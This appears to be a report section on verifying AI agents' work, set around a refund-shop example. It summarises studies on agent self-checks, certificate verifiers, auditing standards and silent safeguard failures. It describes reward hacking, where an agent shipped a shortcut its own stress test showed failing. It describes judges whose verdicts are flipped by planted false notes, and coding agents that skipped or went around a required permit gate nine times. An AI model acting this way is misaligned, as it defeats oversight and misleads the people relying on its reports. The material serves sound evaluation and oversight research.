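Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten models as agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Each model attempted the 89 tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. For each run, the researchers found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point on a fresh system, and ran the official test. They then compared the result with that of the agent's own check.

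A check counted only if the agent gathered outside evidence about the finished solution, for example by running a test, compiling the program or opening the file it had produced. A statement that the work "looks correct" did not count. Narrow checks were included, even one that only confirmed that the output file existed.

| Question | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check a complete solution? | 99.5% |
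| How many wrong solutions did the check detect? | 61% |
| If the check found an error, how often was the solution wrong? | 93% |
| If the check found no error, how often was the solution right? | 52% |
| How many of the detected errors did the agent then repair? | 49% |

Only 32% of the first solutions were right, so passing the check raised the chance that a solution was right by 20 percentage points, to 52%. The refund agent is right far more often, so most of the refunds it passes would be correct even if the check detected nothing. The detection rate is therefore more useful to the shop. If the agent detected 61 of its 100 bad refunds, it would report the other 39 as both paid and checked.

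Stronger models were not better at finding their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 49% of their first solutions right but detected only 50% and 58% of the wrong ones, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 70%. This is probably because the mistakes a strong model still makes are subtler. But the strong models fixed over 70% of the errors they detected, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

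Although self-checks are weak evidence that the work is right, they are still a good way to improve it. Accuracy rose from 32% for the first solutions to 57% by the end of the runs.

The percentages contain some error because they depend on three models' votes about when each solution was complete and what the agent's check had found. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, individual models matched the human labels 77% to 87% of the time.

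Luo and colleagues also trained three Qwen3.5 models to check their work better. Each model produced a solution, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. The researchers kept the runs that passed the official test and trained the weaker model only on GLM-5.2's part of them. Success on Terminal-Bench rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, 4 to 9 points more than when the weaker model was trained on complete runs by GLM-5.2. Training a model on corrections of its own mistakes apparently helps. On average, the success rate of first solutions rose by 5.5 points, and the later gain from checking and repair grew by 7.2 points. The second figure combines detection with repair, so it doesn't measure how much detection alone improved.

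### A judge that defers to a note

An inspecting judge gathers its own evidence, which should protect it from other people's opinions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges that could read an agent's full record and inspect its finished work, for example by running code or querying a database. The tasks came from five datasets and had known outcomes.

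Each judge first assessed every run three times without a hint. The researchers then added a one-sentence hint to the judge's instructions that contradicted its majority verdict without giving any evidence. If the judge had passed the run, the hint said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that the agent had left some requirements unmet; if the judge had failed it, the hint said that the agent had met them all.

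| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with false notes | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 47% | 287 of 747 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 51% | 196 of 691 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 55% | 169 of 707 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 67% | 78 of 731 (11%) |

The accuracy with false notes is a worst case, in which a note appears only where the judge would otherwise have been right. Even so, the false notes made the most accurate judge the least accurate. Results on some groups of tasks were much worse than the averages. On database tasks, for example, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%).

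A weaker remark had a smaller effect. When the note's writer said they had only skimmed the run and thought the agent "might not have" finished, judges reversed an average of 11% of their correct verdicts.

The two Claude judges had usually investigated properly. In one case, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200, confirmed that they met the requirements, and then failed the run because the expert had said it failed. Brown and colleagues attribute 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's to this deference. Opus 4.7 was one of the three models that classified the reversals, but three people who labelled 97 reversals also put 73% of them in this category. Telling a judge to investigate more thoroughly is therefore unlikely to help much, and the Claude judges reversed more verdicts in the runs they investigated longest.

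The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note spoiled | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line saying that earlier reviews may be unreliable and the judge must reach its own conclusion | 5% | 12% |
| A page of advice drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that demands specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
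| A second pass that overturns a "fail" without specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

(The 18% is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the previous table, perhaps because it gives each dataset equal weight.)

The one-line instruction worked best against false notes, but it also removed more than half of the cases in which a note had helped. Brown and colleagues therefore argue against simply hiding earlier opinions from a judge. About a third of the helpful changes came from a new and better investigation, and the rest came from rereading the same evidence or from deferring to a note that happened to be right. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note it was meant to counter, so it may work less well against other hints.

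It is probably safest to get the refund checker's verdict before showing the model anyone's opinion. If a clerk suspects a problem, the shop can then pass the suspicion on as a question. In a separate test where Sonnet 4.6 listed the errors in failed runs, asking it to check for particular errors changed its answers less than half as much, on average, as telling it those errors were present.

### Turning a claim into checks

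A model judge asked for one overall verdict can give any piece of evidence any weight. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks the verdict into smaller questions. It divides the work among six model roles, and an ordinary program computes the verdict from their results.

Although the researchers didn't test it on refunds, the $686 refund shows how it works:

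1. One model lists the claims in the agent's work, such as "the refund reached the right account", before any check has run.
2. Another model turns each claim into obligations, which are conditions that must hold if the claim is true. For the final result, it works from the task alone and never sees the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine the task as the part it finished.
3. A critic looks for a case that meets every obligation but is still wrong, such as a payment that later came back. It also looks for a correct case that would fail, such as a payment that succeeded on the second attempt. The system then repairs the obligations.
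4. For each obligation, one model proposes a procedure, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the result answers the question. The procedure might be a query to the payments ledger.
5. The program combines the results into a certificate, which contains the claims, the obligations, the saved evidence and a verdict.

The possible verdicts are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. A crash or a missing result never counts as a pass. If the only evidence for the final result is the agent's own tool log, the verdict is "unverified". A verdict of "refuted" needs conclusive evidence. A certificate can still be wrong, because models interpret the task and choose the procedures.

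Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks, by asking it to pick the best run for each task. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the other 53 the five runs had all passed or all failed. They compared the system with LLM-as-a-Verifier, an earlier system that reads the record of each run and gives it a score.

| System | Correct choice, all 89 tasks | Correct choice, 36 mixed tasks |
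|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published version | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |

The paper describes a gain of six tasks over the strongest baseline, but this compares it with the version that uses the same model. The gain over the best published version is about two tasks, too small to establish that one system is better. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as correct if a passing run tied for first place, so the system didn't always single out a good run.

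The certificates made the six misses on mixed tasks easy to diagnose. In two, the system accepted a failed run because its checks relied on files the agent had changed. In two others, it rejected the only good run because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

The researchers also connected the system to an agent, so that the agent could correct its mistakes before finishing. The number solved rose from 63 to 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, from 8 to 11 of 12 problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and from 37 to 45 of 50 computer security tasks. Each agent tried each task only once. The checked agent took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the quality of the checks.

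Certifying a finished run took tens of minutes. At 20 minutes each, checking 10,000 refunds would take more than 3,300 hours, so the method suits rare and expensive mistakes.

### A wrong answer with a perfect score

In one run, the certificate contradicted the official score. The agent had to write a fast program to find the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and a matching vector v. The task statement required Av to equal λv within a small tolerance. The official test gave the program full marks.

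For a matrix A with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the program used the shortcut v = (b, λ − a) to compute an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. This is right in exact arithmetic, but computers round large numbers. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one in which a and b were about −5.4 × 10²³ and c was −0.53. Here λ is so close to a that the computer stores them as the same number, so λ − a becomes 0 and the program returns v = (−1, 0). Av should equal λv, but the second entry of Av is 0.53 and the second entry of λv is 0. A different formula gives a correct answer for the same matrix.

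The official test missed this because it checked the answers for only one random matrix of each size. Its speed test generated 100 more per size but never checked their answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. That term may be too strong, because few users would supply such a matrix. However, the agent's own stress test had reported a failure on a matrix of this size, and the agent delivered the shortcut anyway. Either way, the program breaks the task's stated condition, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying the numbers, without having to trust the model that found the matrix.

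### Questions that rules can settle

One can reasonably object to using a model to verify another model at all. Whether an approval came before a payment is a question with an exact answer, and asking a model adds a chance of error. A programmer can find the faulty rule in a program, but a model's mistake could come from the prompt, a missing document or a misreading, and the model may answer the same question differently next time.

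The case for using a model as the checker is that rules catch only the problems their author thought of. If a program finds nothing wrong with a refund, the refund may still be wrong in a way the program's rules don't cover. The official test for the eigenvalue task was also a fixed set of rules, and it didn't include the very large numbers that a model later tried.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a model can suggest what to check and software can then check it. The eigenvalue error was found this way. The shop's program can check amounts, dates and approvals, and the model can answer narrow questions about the rest. "Does this message ask for money back on order 5512?" is easier to answer and to test than "Was this refund handled correctly?" The model should also be able to answer "can't tell".

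### Work with no test to run

Sometimes nearly everything that matters in a result is a question of judgement. Suppose the shop asks an agent to report on why refunds have risen. A program can check the report's arithmetic, but it has no record to check the explanation against.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power. The researchers who wrote those papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

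The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

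The agents also had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The reviewers' verdict was right, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of changing the research.

Two bad papers can't establish how good the AI reviewers are, though. The study included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The human verdicts may also be biased, because the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But blind review is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

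The shop could copy this method on a small scale. If an employee has already investigated last year's refunds but has not shared the findings, the agent can investigate them too, and the employee can grade its report. She will notice gaps that a general reader, human or model, would probably miss.

### Qualifying a model judge

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation systems either treat a model judge's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections. Testing the judge first on cases with known answers is safer.

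The shop needs a set of refunds it knows are good and a set it knows are bad. The labels should come from the ledger or a person who has read the original records, because labels from another model may repeat the judge's mistakes. The cases prepared for trying out the acceptance test are a good start, but the shop should add cases with subtle faults, especially any the refund agent has missed before. Whoever writes the judge's prompt shouldn't see these cases, because a prompt adjusted to fit them will seem more accurate than it is.

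The judge then assesses every case, preferably several times, and the shop calculates the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The earlier trial, in which a checker caught 8 of 10 bad refunds and flagged 9 of 90 good ones, was too small to estimate the catch rate precisely. Catching 8 of 10 is consistent with a true catch rate of 49% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval). Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%.

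Both rates are necessary to interpret the judge's results later. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of work a judge passes is generally a biased estimate of the share that is good. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for adjusting an acceptance limit, which for the shop's flags becomes:

> Share flagged = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × share that is bad

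If the shop can tolerate 1% bad refunds, a judge with the earlier checker's rates should flag no more than 10% + 70% × 1% = 10.7% of refunds, or 1,070 per 10,000, as in the earlier example.

The formula works poorly when faults are rare. If the false-alarm rate was measured on 90 good refunds, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Even if the catch rate is exactly 80%, the same 10.7% flag rate could then mean that anywhere from 0% to 7% of refunds are bad. The shop should use this judge to find individual refunds for a clerk to examine, and the ledger to count the bad ones.

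An average can also hide a bias that affects only some cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates a judge that favours long answers. A student uses it to assess a feature that makes writing plainer and therefore shorter. The feature improves the writing, but the judge's preference for length cancels out the gain, so the student sees no effect. A sample with human labels reveals the bias and reverses the conclusion. To detect such biases, the shop should calculate both rates separately for long and short customer messages, and for large and small refunds. Following Brown and colleagues, it should also repeat some cases with a false note attached.

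The results apply only to the model and prompt that the shop tested. Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra and kept the rest of their system the same. On one task, Luna had verified a wrong result, but Terra marked it as partial. Luna had also refuted a correct result because no record showed a version number, but Terra found other evidence and verified it. Both models accepted a failed database repair because they checked it against the agent's own repaired copy. The researchers chose tasks where Luna had made known errors, so the comparison doesn't show how often switching models changes the verdict.

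A small change to the prompt can matter as much. The one-line instruction that protected Sonnet 4.6 from false notes also made it ignore useful ones, and a team that measured only one of these effects would have missed the other.

The shop should therefore rerun every labelled case whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. It should do the same when the refund agent changes, because a new agent may make mistakes that the old cases don't cover. It should also ask the vendor for a fixed version of the judge's model so that it doesn't change without notice.

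## Who should run the check and what existing rules require

Retesting a checker helps only if whoever runs the test is willing to report a bad result. Suppose a test shows that the shop's approval rule has been off for a week and that three refunds above $500 went out without a manager seeing them. Who ran the test partly determines whether the shop's directors hear about it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control over the checker from 0 to 3:

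| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the checker risks by reporting a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent itself or the team that operates it | Its own reputation |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Trouble with its own manager |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation hires and pays | Losing the client |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access | Little that the organisation can impose |

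At grade 0, the refund team's members may honestly think the three refunds were harmless, since they would have approved them anyway.

At grade 1, a clerk from another team finds the fault. She has no mistake of her own to hide, but she and the refund team report to the same operations director, who may have promised the board that the agent would save money.

At grade 2, the director can't dismiss the checker, but he can hire a different firm next year. Paying the same fee regardless of the result removes the most direct pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, says this isn't enough because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings.

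At grade 3, the director loses that power too. For example, an insurer that covers the shop's losses could appoint and pay the auditor, since the insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault. The auditor's right of access matters as much as who pays the fee, because without it the shop could delay handing over records such as the approval log for two months. However, an insurer's auditor may be biased toward finding faults, since a negative report could justify a higher premium.

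The scale has no obvious place for an internal audit department that reports to the board instead of the operations director. Such a department is probably better than grade 1, but the company still pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments of this kind too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

### What insiders know

Moving the check further from the refund team also has a drawback. Suppose the manager approves large refunds in a batch without opening any of the requests. The log shows 40 approvals under her name, each made before the refund was paid. An outside auditor who reads only the log will find nothing wrong, but the clerk at the next desk knows she doesn't open the requests.

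An insider may also know that last week's software update changed how the shop stores amounts, or that staff use a second refund screen when the first one is slow. The documents the shop thinks to send an auditor may not mention either fact.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff about how they make decisions in practice, partly because this shows how far to trust the written records. They also recommend protected channels for employees who report problems. They would let recent employees work on a narrow part of an audit, but not lead it, when few outsiders have the necessary skills.

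The shop could combine the two kinds of knowledge by having the clerk help write the list of checks and someone outside her reporting line run them and report the results.

### What a change of control is worth

Ghanem and Al-Bander quantify the effect of control in a mathematical model of an audit. They assume that a checker who has found a fault reports it with a probability of 0 at grade 0, 0.6 at grade 1, 0.9 at grade 2 and 1 at grade 3. Zero is a severe assumption, since some teams do report the faults they find. They then calculate the share of the agent's missed faults that an audit would both find and report, for whichever of four fault types the audit handles worst.

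An outside firm that runs the agent's own model family reports 8.9% of those faults. An internal team that uses different models and a deterministic program reports 51.6%, or 30.6% on a more cautious assumption about how different its models are. Both keep records that would reveal tampering. An organisation therefore gains very little by hiring an outside firm to run the same checker.

Nobody has measured the four reporting probabilities, and the results are not evidence about any real agent. If internal teams reported only one fault in ten, the internal team's 51.6% would fall to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's result. An organisation where bad news rarely reaches senior managers should probably change who controls the check before it buys better software.

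### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have dealt with these problems for much longer. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standards cover financial statements, not AI agents, but few other rules are as detailed about when to believe an organisation's account of itself.

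PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence partly by its source. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. A company has a stake in what its accounts show and can alter its own records, while its bank normally gains nothing by misstating the balance. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also generally more reliable than evidence she gets through someone else.

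The same standard states that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. A thousand "paid" messages from the refund agent are no better than one, because they all depend on the same agent. Asking the company's staff also isn't enough to show that a control works, so the auditor can't rely only on the manager's word that she approves every large refund.

If the shop sends the auditor a downloaded copy of the payments ledger, she has to find out how the shop obtained and stored it, then either check the file for changes or test the shop's controls over it. The PCAOB (2025) applies this requirement to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor could avoid most of that work by logging in to the payment company's system herself.

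### Confirming a refund with the bank

Auditors often write to a company's bank or customers to verify a fact, a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies herself. Otherwise the company could leave out bad items, redirect a request to a friend or edit a reply.

These risks are real. The PCAOB replaced its previous confirmation standard partly because inspectors kept finding problems with auditors' confirmations, according to the Federal Register (2023). It had also taken enforcement action over failures that included losing control of the confirmation process.

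An auditor who wants to confirm the shop's large refunds for March can write to the payment company, which holds the shop's money as a bank would. To find out whether a customer received a refund, she would have to ask the customer.

The auditor should select the refunds from the payment company's records, because a list from the agent would omit any refund the agent had failed to report. She should also find the payment company's address herself. The request can state the amount and ask whether it is right, or leave a blank for the recipient to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because the recipient can't simply tick "agree", but fewer people answer.

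The refund agent should have no part in this. If it manages the shop's mailbox, it could read the reply first and pass on a summary, and the auditor would again be relying on the agent's account. Software that carries the messages poses the same risk. AS 2310 allows an intermediary only if its protections against interception work and the company can't override them, which rules out a connection that the refund team administers.

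The standard then tells the auditor what to do with the result:

| What comes back | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| "$686 sent 2 March, returned 18 March" | Finds out whether the accounts are wrong, a control has failed, or both |
| No reply | Asks again, then looks for other evidence |
| A reply by telephone only | Treats it as no reply |
| A reply sent to the shop | Asks the payment company to send it to her directly; otherwise treats it as no reply |
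| A reply from an unfamiliar address | Considers whether someone has altered it, and looks for other evidence if she can't tell |

The other evidence could include viewing the account on the institution's secure website. Under the standard, such direct access can also replace cash confirmation from the start, and a program can check all 10,000 refunds this way. A missing reply never counts as agreement. Jeon proposed the same rule for software checks that can't reach a result.

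Auditors sometimes send confirmation requests that need a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The PCAOB calls these negative confirmations and doesn't accept them as sufficient evidence on their own, because a recipient who doesn't reply may have thrown the request away. A shop that investigates refunds only when customers complain relies on silence in much the same way.

Negative confirmations can still help alongside other tests. The standard's examples include cases where the risk is low, the items are many, small and similar, or the auditor has tested the controls or has good reason to expect few errors. These conditions fit the shop's thousands of $40 refunds fairly well once somebody has tested the approval rule, but not its 40 refunds above $500.

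A confirmation can't show whether the approval rule works. AS 1105 lists ways to test a control, including inspecting records for signs of authorisation, watching staff at work and repeating the procedure. It warns that watching covers only the time the auditor is there, and that people may behave differently when watched.

Accounting firms do not always check their own software so strictly. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the country's six largest firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

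### What AI rules ask for

Rules on checking AI are newer and much less specific. Useful points of comparison are who controls the checker, whether it shares components with the system it checks, and who could have altered the records.

| Rule | What it asks for | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | Records, in part |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | None directly |
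| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Monitoring by the organisation that uses the system | None directly |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Assessment by the company itself or by an outside "notified body" | Control |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Impartial certifiers of AI management systems | Control |
| UK AI Risk Management Toolkit | Separate or outside testers, logs and preserved records, as suggestions | Control and records, in part |
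| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent bias audits of automated hiring tools | Control |

The table follows Ghanem and Al-Bander's analysis, and the UK row also draws on the toolkit itself. None of these rules addresses whether the checker runs on the same model as the system it checks.

The four articles of the EU AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties they impose until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group.

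Article 12 requires logs but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident, so a company could comply with a log that its own administrators can rewrite. Article 43 distinguishes between a company that assesses itself and one that goes to a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Ghanem and Al-Bander place notified bodies at grade 3, but they seem closer to grade 2, because manufacturers in the EU usually choose and pay the body that assesses them.

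ISO/IEC 42006 applies one level higher, to the organisations that certify other organisations' AI management systems. Compliance with it can show that a certifier is impartial, but a management system certificate can't show whether the refund agent paid the right customer.

Local Law 144, in force since 2023, defines an independent auditor only in terms of control, so an auditor could meet the definition while using the same model as the hiring tool. Ghanem and Al-Bander think adding minimum requirements for the checker and the records would take only a modest change to the law's text.

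The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is guidance for public bodies, not law. Its list of possible treatments for AI risks includes adversarial testing by experts from outside the project team. It also includes tests by separate teams, to counter groupthink and reluctance to abandon work already heavily invested in. Elsewhere, it suggests logging what the system does and preserving material for later review.

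Under the toolkit, a team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. Suppose a department uses an agent to repay overpaid fees and rates the risk of wrong payments 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, for a score of 12. It then hires outside testers, lowers the likelihood to 2 and records a score of 6. Nothing in the toolkit prevents this, even if the testers use the agent's own model and the agent's operators can edit the logs.

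Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest writing all three grades beside each such treatment. In the toolkit, "model analysis" means measuring the accuracy and bias of the system itself, which needn't involve another model. Ghanem and Al-Bander read it as a second model's estimate of how likely a risk is, so their objection that the two models might share blind spots goes too far.

For high-risk systems, they tentatively propose a minimum of grade 2 on all three questions, though they describe the thresholds as placeholders. Their own calculations are evidence against a fixed minimum. The internal team with different models would fail the minimum on control, yet it reports 51.6% of missed faults, compared with 45.8% for an audit that just meets the minimum. A better rule might require an organisation to publish the three grades and let buyers and insurers judge the combination.

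### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

The shop also depends on the developer of its agent's model, a company it can't inspect. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit of such a company can establish. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing through the developer's interface, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
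| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; internal documents, staff interviews, a partial view inside the systems | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

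At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. A financial auditor could not do that, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models because it provides more evidence than self-assessment. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2, where auditors repeat some of the company's tests and verify that the model they examined is the one customers use.

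Independence requirements get stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 calls for standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between auditor and developer, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay, which corresponds to Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 3.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of the people arguing for more audits would also carry them out.

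A buyer can use the levels to interpret an audit summary. "We found no evidence" is a much weaker statement after three weeks of testing through an interface than after a year with access to internal records. At any level, an audit of the developer doesn't cover the instructions, tools and approval rule that the shop added to the model.

### The case for an outside audit, and its cost

The main argument for outside audits is that publication alone can't settle many claims about AI. Companies have good reason to keep some of the evidence secret, such as details of their security, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. An outside auditor can examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. Without an audit, customers have to either trust the company or not use its product.

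Cost is the simplest objection. If the shop's 40 large refunds a month average $700, they total $336,000 a year, about the price of the cheapest audit in the table. That price is for examining an AI developer, so the two aren't really comparable, but the shop clearly needs a much smaller check. It could ask the accountants who already audit its books to confirm a sample of large refunds.

Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes. They want each certificate to name the version and settings it covers, and to lose its status automatically when these change materially. This would prevent a company from using an old result to advertise a new model, but continuous monitoring adds to the cost.

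### Access and secrecy

Developers mostly give outsiders access voluntarily, under individually negotiated contracts that few people see. Some developers do not disclose who tested their models. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, including the auditor's freedom to choose methods. They would also adopt a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. In the shop example, refusing to produce the approval log would count against the claim that the approval rule works.

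Companies have reason to worry about secrecy, because an auditor with full access might see customers' data or the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Corporate takeovers pose a similar problem, so buyers use small teams who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. To limit the same risk, an AI auditor could work on the company's premises or on a monitored computer.

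Secure hardware is less mature, but it could protect both the developer's secrets and the auditor's. The auditor needs to keep its test questions secret because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure hardware system, but so far only with small models that customers don't use.

Secrecy can also limit what the published report includes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board receive the full version and the public a summary, with the auditor confirming that the summary is fair. METR has similarly read the unredacted version of a safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

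### Auditors who need the client

Auditor capture is the hardest objection to answer. An auditor who depends on a company for income or access may become lenient without any explicit pressure. AI developers take part in outside testing by choice, so an auditor who publishes a damaging report may not get to test the next model.

Other industries restrict how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An AI auditor that earned the same fee from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and at least 11 to stay below 10%. There may not be enough leading developers for that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors also take on other kinds of work.

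Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessment of leading AI models in January 2026. Many experts own shares in the companies they would assess. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold.

Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide fund could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues find this promising but don't recommend a specific arrangement, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

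A shop can decide who hires its checker, even though it can't create an oversight board. The shop's own board or head of finance should choose the outside accountant, agree the fee before the work starts and receive the report directly. The manager of the refund agent should answer the accountant's questions and correct factual errors, but should have no say in whether the accountant is rehired the next year.

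## How safeguards fail without anyone noticing

A silent failure occurs when a safeguard fully or partly stops working without an error or an alert. An accountant who visits once a year can confirm that the approval rule worked on the refunds she sampled, but the rule could stop working the day after she leaves.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows one personal-assistant agent system through eight weeks of continuous use. The system's defences included 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 governance checks. Wu still documented 22 incidents, and at least 28 times an error signal failed to reach a person in a form they could act on. Thousands of tests therefore don't rule out silent failures, though a study of one system can't establish how common they are.

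The shop's controls on large refunds could fail in at least six ways while the dashboard still showed zero unapproved refunds above $500.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen at the shop |
|---|---|
| The rule never loads | The gateway starts without the file that contains the rule |
| Using the rule is optional | The agent can request approval, but it can also pay without it |
| A failed lookup counts as "nothing found" | The ledger doesn't respond, and the software records a total of $0 |
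| Somebody changes a setting | A manager raises the limit to $5,000 for a holiday sale and leaves it there |
| The model or the traffic changes | A model that looks for split refunds misses more of them after an update |
| A new route opens | The agent gets a tool for issuing store credit, which the rule doesn't cover |

### Rules that never loaded

A guardrail package is a ready-made set of rules for screening what an agent reads or does. It may start normally even if some of its rules are missing. For example, a package running only 3 of its 40 rules would still answer every request. It would also raise fewer alarms than before, which the people monitoring it might mistake for a good sign.

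Sometimes developers never connect a rule. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examines tools that use AI to look for security flaws in code. One of them, raptor, comes with documented search queries that no scan runs. Another, VVAH, includes a complete analyser for one type of flaw, but none of the tool's supplied profiles turns it on. Anyone who read the documentation would reasonably assume that both tools looked for these flaws.

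A safeguard can also load completely and then run only some of its checks. Jeon describes a quality gate, a set of automatic checks meant to block faulty software releases. One of its databases had not been set up, so every check that needed it raised an error. The gate marked those checks as unavailable, found no violations among the rest and passed. One part of the gate had run neither of its two checks, and another had run six of eight.

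This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign was that the gate finished in 48 seconds, and few people investigate a check because it runs quickly. Jeon then made the gate compare the number of checks it had run with the number it should have run, and the next build failed.

The repair addressed only whether the checks ran. Separate work found that one of the gate's detectors was within 0.000177 percentage points of no longer firing. If that detector had stopped firing, the repaired gate would still have passed.

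*Bounded Loops* reports a simpler version of the problem. A software project ran its tests before its type check, which looks for errors such as text where the program expects a number. Each job ended when a test failed, so the type check had never run, yet every job showed green.

### Safeguards that people or agents can skip

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) is a practitioner's first-hand account of a "permit gate" for coding agents working on an app for music fans. Every change to the app needed a permit file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that it worked. The agents had project instructions, in bold type, not to treat the permit as optional, but they skipped it, broke it or went around it nine times, and each time the change ended up in the main version of the code.

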